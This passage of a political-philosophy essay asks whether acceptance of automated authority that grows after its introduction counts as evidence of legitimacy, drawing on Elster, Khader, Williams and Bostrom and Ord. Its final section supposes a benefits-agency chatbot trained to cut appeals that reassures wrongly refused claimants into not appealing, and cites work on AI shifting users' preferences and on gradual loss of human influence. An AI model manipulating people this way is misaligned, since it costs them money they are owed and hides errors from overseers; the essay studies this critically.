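| 50% | 62% |
| 70% | 53% |

In the last row, majority support provides almost no information, because the chance was already 50% before anyone asked the public. A result like this would occur if people got used to whatever was in place, or if an authority could shape opinion of itself. The second possibility is why Bernard Williams held that acceptance does not count if the power in question produced it. Acceptance is also poor evidence about faults that people cannot see, such as a fraud model's error rate.

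### From checking a rule to making one

A speed camera compares a driver's speed with a limit that the driver could read on a sign. British law also forbids careless driving, defined as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. An AI that issued fines for this offence from road footage would have to decide how a careful driver behaves in heavy rain, beside a playground or with an ambulance close behind. Those answers are not posted on any sign, so the AI would be filling in the rule as well as checking whether people had followed it. Someone who accepts that a camera may check their speed against a posted limit has not thereby agreed to let an AI decide what counts as careful driving.

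Lazar draws a related distinction between systems that only apply rules people programmed in advance and systems whose behaviour comes from their own learning. The first kind may be just a tool, and the people who put it in place hold the power. The second kind may itself hold power if it works too fast and on too large a scale for its designers to control. Drivers know which officials to blame when a camera enforces a foolish speed limit. But if a learning system treats a manoeuvre as careless, the officials who bought it may be unable to say why, and voting them out might not change the decisions.

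The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued that AI raises no new demand for legitimacy when institutions use it within systems that already coerce people. Stone and Mittelstadt respond that legitimacy depends on the power relationship, not on coercion. They argue that a change in the power or in who holds it creates a new relationship, which needs its own justification. But they accept that existing legitimate powers need no further authorisation. By this reasoning, a police force that already fines speeding drivers may need little new authority to measure their speed with a camera.

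Even replacing a patrol with a speed camera matters, because automation makes punishment more likely. Suppose a patrol catches one speeding driver in 1,000 and a camera catches one in 10. With a £100 fine, drivers who speed past that point would pay an average of £10 each time instead of 10p, although Parliament has not changed the penalty. An AI that judges careless driving would change both the chance of punishment and what people can be punished for.

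Past acceptance also loses most of its value as evidence. Britons' growing belief that speed cameras save lives doesn't show how well an AI would judge careful driving. People also seem to treat different systems differently, as Europeans and Americans did when Wang and colleagues asked them about conventional and AI traffic surveillance.

Variable speed limits are a borderline case. On some English motorways, software can lower the limit when traffic builds up, which sets a binding rule for drivers. But it selects from a short list of limits that people approved in advance, and signs show drivers the current limit. Someone who accepted fixed limits has not automatically accepted this arrangement. Still, a legislature could authorise it knowing fairly well what the software would do.

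If a legislature gave an AI the power to decide what counts as careless driving, it would be approving thousands of judgements it could not foresee. It could narrow that power, and partly answer the objection to secret decisions, by requiring the operator to publish the AI's standard in advance and send disputed cases to a court. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a paper on rule by algorithm, argues that opacity makes such rule illegitimate when it leads to breaches of the public's rights, but not by itself. The more precisely the published standard settled cases, the more the AI would resemble a speed camera, and the more rule-making would return to people whom voters can remove.

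## Whether acquired acceptance is an adaptive preference

A driver who once opposed a road charge and now supports it may have learned that it works, or may have stopped wanting to drive into town because it became expensive. Many philosophers would call the new view in the second case an adaptive preference, meaning a preference formed by adjusting, often unconsciously, to limited options. They disagree about whether such preferences should count for less than others, and so about how far public support in a survey taken ten years after a system is introduced can justify the system.

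### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox finds that he cannot reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, the social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable to criticize the utilitarian idea that a policy is good if it satisfies people's wants. A utilitarian of this kind would see no loss in fencing off the grapes, because the fox no longer wants them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he believes he can't have them, so his opinion of them is a weak justification for fencing them off.

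According to the 2016 preface to *Sour Grapes*, Elster argued that if people can adapt to anything, every policy will satisfy them. Suppose 70% of a city's residents would come to support a road charge if the council introduced one, and 70% would be just as content with free roads if it did not. A later poll would show a satisfied majority either way, so the council could not use it to choose between the two policies.

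Elster judges a preference by how it arose. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* explains that Elster thought people can freely reshape their own wants, as the ancient Stoics tried to do, but that most adaptation happens without anyone choosing it. By this standard, some of Stockholm's support for its road charge looks suspect, because many residents did not remember changing their minds, let alone deciding to.

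Elster also suggested a check that does not require knowing people's private thoughts. If people want something and know they are free to do without it, necessity cannot have shaped their preference. An acne patient in Utah who likes the AI prescriber and could see a doctor instead passes this check. A benefit claimant who approves of an agency's software but has no other agency to use does not pass, although the claimant may still have good reasons for approving.

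### People who have learned to want little

The economist Amartya Sen concluded that contentment is a bad measure of how well a person's life is going, because someone who is underfed and homeless may report being fairly happy after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". The philosopher Martha Nussbaum is concerned with people who do not want basic goods because injustice, ignorance or habit has distorted their preferences. Ingrid Robeyns compares these views in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*.

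The philosopher Serene Khader gives the most precise definition of the three. She calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, they formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and we think they would not have formed it in better conditions. A commuter who drifts into accepting a small road toll may fail Elster's test, but that acceptance would not be adaptive by Khader's definition, because a small toll does not threaten anyone's basic flourishing. If a hungry claimant has deliberately trained himself not to mind that software stopped his food money, his acceptance could pass Elster's test and still be adaptive by Khader's definition.

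Khader's approach usefully directs attention to the people with the most to lose from automated authority. It also requires somebody to decide what flourishing is, and outsiders can get this wrong. Khader warns that they may mistake a practical obstacle for a state of mind, misread a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. For example, a lack of payslips, rather than low expectations, may stop a claimant from appealing.

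The evidence is mixed on how common adaptive preferences are. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's study of Britons born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether those who could stay in full-time education at 16 chose to. But David Clark, reviewing research on poorer countries, found only limited support for the idea that people adapt to deprivation. None of this research concerned automated systems, so it doesn't show how many people who accept a fraud score have merely lowered their expectations.

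### When adjusting is reasonable

Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. In the version of his argument that Breakey quotes, such a preference is rational if its holder would endorse it after examining it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune. She is now free of them and loves the game. Although her enthusiasm began in coercion, stopping her from playing would harm her.

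People can adjust to a good policy in the same way. Suppose a speed camera goes up outside a school. A driver who used to pass at 38 miles per hour is angry for a month, settles at 30 and eventually stops wanting to go faster. His preferences have adapted to his options, but he is calmer, the children are safer, and he might well be glad of the change if someone explained it to him. Breakey points out that wanting what you cannot get brings disappointment, worry and wasted effort, and even Nussbaum agrees that people are better off for giving up the childhood wish to fly.

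Breakey calls this kind of change Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, and separates it from others that look similar from outside.

| What has changed | What the person might think |
|---|---|
| The preference (Hellenistic adaptation) | "Driving in at rush hour isn't worth the charge, and I no longer miss it." |
| A belief about the thing itself (sour grapes) | "Driving in was never quicker than the train", although it was |
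| A moral belief | "I would still like to speed here, but it is wrong." |
| The hope of being heard (resignation) | "The agency won't listen, so there is no point in objecting." |

All four people might tell a pollster that they accept the system, although the last still dislikes it. Breakey makes a similar complaint about one of Nussbaum's examples, Vasanti, whose husband abused her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. In Breakey's view, she had resigned herself to it but had not come to prefer it. Survey researchers could detect some of this resignation by asking people whether they would return to the old arrangement if they could.

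The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Two claimants might both approve of software that often stops honest people's payments, one having come to accept it after years without an alternative and the other having always liked computers. If their approval is a bad reason to keep the software, it seems equally bad in both cases, because the software harms honest people. Dorsey's argument is a useful warning against dismissing a preference just because it is adaptive. However, the history of a preference still matters when approval is used as evidence. If claimants would have approved of any software after a few years, their approval is weak evidence of this software's merits.

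Calling a preference adaptive can also seem paternalistic. A researcher who discounts poor people's opinions on this ground is telling them that they do not know their own minds, and the researcher may be wrong. Officials could also abuse the idea by dismissing every objection to a new camera as a bias towards the past. Khader's answer is to discuss the suspect preference with the people who hold it and look for a strategy together, which at least lets them reject the diagnosis. Under this approach, a benefits agency would ask claimants what they would change before deciding that they had accepted too much.

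Breakey argues that a reasonable adaptation can support a person's consent to what happens to them but is a poor basis for allocating opportunities to others. Someone who gave up driving because of a toll has found a good way to live with it, but their contentment is no reason to charge a plumber who needs a van and may not be able to give up driving. This seriously limits what acceptance can justify, because nearly every vote to keep an automated system also binds people who have not adapted to it.

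### When a power produces its own acceptance

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a state differs from a gang ruling by terror because it offers its subjects a justification that makes sense to them. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, defends this view against critics who say it depends on hidden moral claims. Williams added the Critical Theory Principle to deal with states that manufacture agreement. Under this principle, if a coercive power has made people accept its justification, their acceptance does not count in its favour.

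The reasoning is like the objection to a witness who vouches for himself. Williams imagined people who learned from instructors to believe that their society is just. The instructors hold their positions only because of that society, and the people would find no independent reason to trust them. A claimant would be in a similar position if the only evidence that a fraud score was accurate came from the agency that used it.

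Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle is too broad. Suppose a ruler persecutes a minority, which gives the majority a shared identity that makes them loyal. The ruler's power has produced their acceptance, so the principle discounts it. But the ruler coerced the minority, and Aytac does not think that the majority are dominated just because their judgement is biased. He compares them with a citizen who becomes careless about her safety after the police arrest an attacker, since the arrest influenced her but nobody coerced her.

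Aytac therefore adds the condition that acceptance is discounted only if the power also acts, directly or indirectly, on the people who accept it. Acceptance produced by compulsory indoctrination at school would still be discounted, as would acceptance produced by censorship, which leaves people unable to form an informed opinion. The added condition is a better test of who is dominated, but the original principle seems more useful for deciding what to conclude from a poll. If citizens liked a fraud model because it targeted foreigners, the lack of coercion behind that opinion would not help the foreigners.

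The political theorist Enzo Rossi defends a version of Williams's principle that concerns evidence rather than freedom. He compares a power that shapes belief in its own legitimacy with a scholar who reviews his own paper for a journal. The review might be right, but an editor would be reckless to rely on it. Rossi proposes using history and social science to find out how people came to believe a justification and check whether it fits the facts. For example, historical evidence contradicted apartheid's official stories about ethnic origins.

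For speed cameras, this means asking where the belief that they save lives comes from and whether independent crash studies support it. If the belief came only from the operator's advertising, it would be a weak reason to support the cameras, but that would not prove the cameras useless, a distinction Rossi is careful to make. He also suggests, more tentatively, that once beliefs are free of serious distortion, the people subject to a power should decide whether it is justified, because they best understand its effects. This works better for a toll than for a fraud score, because claimants cannot see the score's error rate.

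Other theorists reject the filter. Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene argue that, for Weber, a power could produce its own acceptance and still be legitimate, as long as its rule fits its subjects' values. Greene also sees value in a stable order that needs little brutality. Those are good reasons to prefer accepted power to hated power, but they do not help determine whether people accept a system because it is good or because someone has hidden its faults from them.

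Some of the ways an authority can produce acceptance should count against it more than others, and propaganda is the clearest case. If an agency advertises its software's successes and hides the mistakes, support may rise whether or not the software works. Honest information can also raise support, but honest information about a bad system would have lowered it.

Removing people's alternative to an automated service is harder to spot than deceiving them, because an agency can do it without saying anything false. If the agency closes its human-run office, then within a few years few claimants may be able to compare the two services. The closure might be sensible for other reasons, but claimants' later lack of complaint would be poor evidence that it was.

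The mere fact that an authority is in place is the weakest reason to dismiss people's acceptance of it. If that were enough, nobody could validly support the courts or schools they grew up with. Williams objected to cases where someone's power is the only reason a person holds a belief, and people who have got used to a camera usually have other reasons too. Status quo bias is a reason to discount their support somewhat, but it does not show that the authority created that support.

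### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a way to expose status quo bias. They were writing about whether to enhance human intelligence, but the method is general. They propose asking anyone who thinks raising a quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad needs to explain why the present level is the right one, since most possible levels are not.

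A driver who pays a road charge of 20 kronor might oppose both a rise to 30 and a cut to 10, and might have a good reason, such as that people have chosen homes and jobs around the current price. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often justify opposing change in both directions, in a passage quoted in LessWrong's entry *reversal test*. Clarke (2016) argues that they overlooked one way of justifying it and that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

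Surveys could apply the test to cameras by asking separately whether people would support more cameras and whether they would support fewer. New Zealand's latest survey comes close, finding that a majority would support more. Attachment to the existing number cannot explain this support, although people may have become attached to cameras in general.

Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test for people who insist the present level is best. Suppose officials check 10% of the refusals that an agency's software issues, and a manager opposes any change to that share. Staff illness is about to cut it to 5%, so the manager hires replacements to keep it at 10%. When the sick staff recover, the share will rise to 15% unless the agency dismisses the replacements. If the manager would keep them, 15% is apparently acceptable, and the earlier opposition to raising the share looks like status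 quo bias. But the manager might only dislike dismissing people, so the result shifts the burden of proof without proving bias.

The same bias affects opinion before a launch. Drivers who opposed Stockholm's congestion charge in 2005 had adapted all their lives to free roads, so their opposition was no better a guide to what they wanted than their later support. A critic who calls the later support adaptive has to explain why the earlier opposition wasn't adaptive too.

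### Four questions about acquired acceptance

These arguments suggest four questions about people who came to accept a system after it arrived. For each question, the table gives a source and the kind of evidence that would help answer it.

| Question | Main source | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Would acceptance survive knowing its cause? | Bruckner's test of endorsement, and Williams | Show people their earlier answers, explain what may have changed them, and ask again |
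| Could people compare the system with an alternative, and leave it? | Elster's freedom to do otherwise | Experience of both arrangements, and the cost of switching |
| Did the authority shape the opinion? | Williams, Aytac and Rossi | Records of publicity, withheld data and closed alternatives |
| Would people choose the system afresh? | Bostrom and Ord | A vote or survey in which neither option is the default |

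The answers should not just be added up. If an authority has hidden its system's errors, for instance, even a huge majority in a later vote would not make up for that. Bruckner's test also needs Breakey's condition that the person be well informed. Claimants who endorse an AI because they wrongly believe that officials would take six months have not properly examined their preference.

A bad answer also leaves open whether the system is good, but it means that supporters should defend the system on other grounds, such as its error rate or the law that authorised it. Good answers would make acceptance stronger evidence in the system's favour, though acceptance still would not amount to consent.

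### Stockholm's vote and Britain's cameras

Stockholm's residents were well placed to compare life with and without the congestion charge, because they had experienced both. Breakey observes that sour-grapes dislike of something tends to vanish once it becomes available. The charge was off when residents voted, so free driving was available again, yet support for the charge held up. This is some evidence that people had not merely talked themselves out of wanting free roads. However, commuters from outside the city paid the charge but had no vote in the city's referendum.

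The referendum is also the closest any of these cases comes to a fresh choice, but voters had already had time to get used to the charge, and they could not vote on terms that politicians added later.

It is less clear whether the authorities shaped opinion. They chose when the trial would take place, and politicians later won support by promising the revenue to a motorway. But that bargain gave people something real to judge, and most newspaper articles that took a side before the launch were against the charge. The public therefore also heard from critics, unlike the people in Williams's case, who hear only from the instructors.

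Nobody knows whether Stockholm residents would still accept the congestion charge if they knew why they had come to accept it. The surveys there mostly questioned different people each time, so researchers could not show residents their own earlier answers. Some studies in Gothenburg did follow the same car owners. Among those who had switched from opposing the charge to supporting it, a researcher could have reminded half of their earlier opposition and explained status quo bias to them, then asked both halves whether they supported the charge. Much lower support in the informed half would suggest that people had supported the charge partly because they hadn't noticed their views change.

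The case for British speed cameras is weaker, mainly because there is less evidence. Few drivers can avoid roads with cameras altogether. Oxfordshire's temporary switch-off let local drivers compare driving with and without the cameras, but the national survey did not report their views separately, so nobody can tell whether the experience made them want the cameras back.

The authorities helped shape British opinion by promoting the cameras and changing the rules on who kept the fines. But drivers also heard plenty of hostile publicity, and they could weigh the rule change for themselves. Britain has never held a national vote on its cameras, and asking people whether there are too many does not show whether they would install the present ones if there were none. One can say only that British acceptance shows few signs of manipulation and that researchers have hardly tested it in other ways.

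### An AI with no human alternative

Suppose a benefits agency lets an AI decide claims and at first allows claimants to ask for an official instead. Two years later it closes the officials' department. Assume that support for the AI stays at 40% among people who have dealt with an official but is 75% among newer claimants, who have known only the AI.

| | Share who have dealt with an official | Total support for the AI |
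|---|---|---|
| At closure | 90% | 44% |
| Eight years later | 30% | 65% (rounded up) |

Acceptance of the AI has grown from a minority to a comfortable majority without anyone changing their mind. The newer claimants may be right, since the AI may have improved and older claimants may remember the officials too fondly. But hardly anyone can now compare the AI with the officials, and the agency is responsible for that, so the rise in acceptance is poor evidence that closing the department was a good idea.

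The agency's system also fails the test of whether people can leave, since claimants who object still need the money. It is unknown whether they would choose the system afresh, and asking them may not help much, because claimants who have never met an official have to imagine one and may picture either a patient listener or a six-month queue. An agency could keep the comparison possible by sending a small random share of claims to officials and publishing how often each kind of decision was upheld on appeal. A rule like Arizona's, which requires voters to renew local cameras every ten years, would give people a repeated choice, but only if somebody could still do the work another way.

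Dependence can make that impossible. Jan Kulveit and colleagues warned in 2025 that people could gradually lose influence over their institutions as AI replaced human work, even if no AI ever seized power. They argued, in part, that governments and companies have served people partly because they needed people's labour and cooperation. An agency that no longer employs caseworkers has one fewer group of people who could refuse to carry out a bad policy.

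Dependence can also hide what people want. Suppose voters think a human-run service would be worth £20 million more to them than the AI. They would drop the AI if switching back cost £5 million, as it might while the old department still exists. With the same preference, they would keep the AI if switching back cost £60 million because the department's staff had left and its records suited only the software. Someone who saw only the second decision could easily mistake it for growing acceptance. Dependence becomes a problem when people can no longer correct or replace the system at a tolerable cost. It is not objectionable in itself, since societies also depend on electricity without much cause for complaint.

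### Systems that influence their users

Unlike speed cameras, some AI systems can influence the preferences by which people judge them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) made this point about recommendation software. Watching a suggested video changes what the user likes, which affects the next suggestion. The paper distinguishes permissible change from manipulation partly by asking how people want their preferences to form. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste by learning about a subject, but not through a process hidden from them.

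In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues argued that standard ways of training AI treat people's preferences as fixed, and so may reward a system for changing what people want instead of serving it. They compared eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for if preferences can change, and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be much use.

Suppose the benefits agency's AI wrongly refuses 100 claimants, of whom 60 would normally appeal and win. The agency adds a chatbot that explains refusals, and trains it to meet an ordinary target, fewer appeals. If the chatbot becomes so reassuring that only 20 of those 60 appeal, 40 more people go without money they are owed. Complaints fall, and a survey might well find that acceptance has risen. That rise is closer to the effect of propaganda than to getting used to a camera, even if no official intended it. The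 agency could reduce the risk by rewarding the chatbot for corrected mistakes instead of fewer appeals.

Influence of this kind also makes it less informative to ask whether people would still accept automated authority if they knew what had caused their acceptance. A claimant whom the chatbot has persuaded to trust software might, on reflection, approve of having been persuaded. Franklin and colleagues note that even an ideal of calm, fully informed reflection depends on what people think good reflection is, and an AI could influence that too. Asking claimants who have never used the chatbot would be a partial check, as long as the agency still had such claimants.
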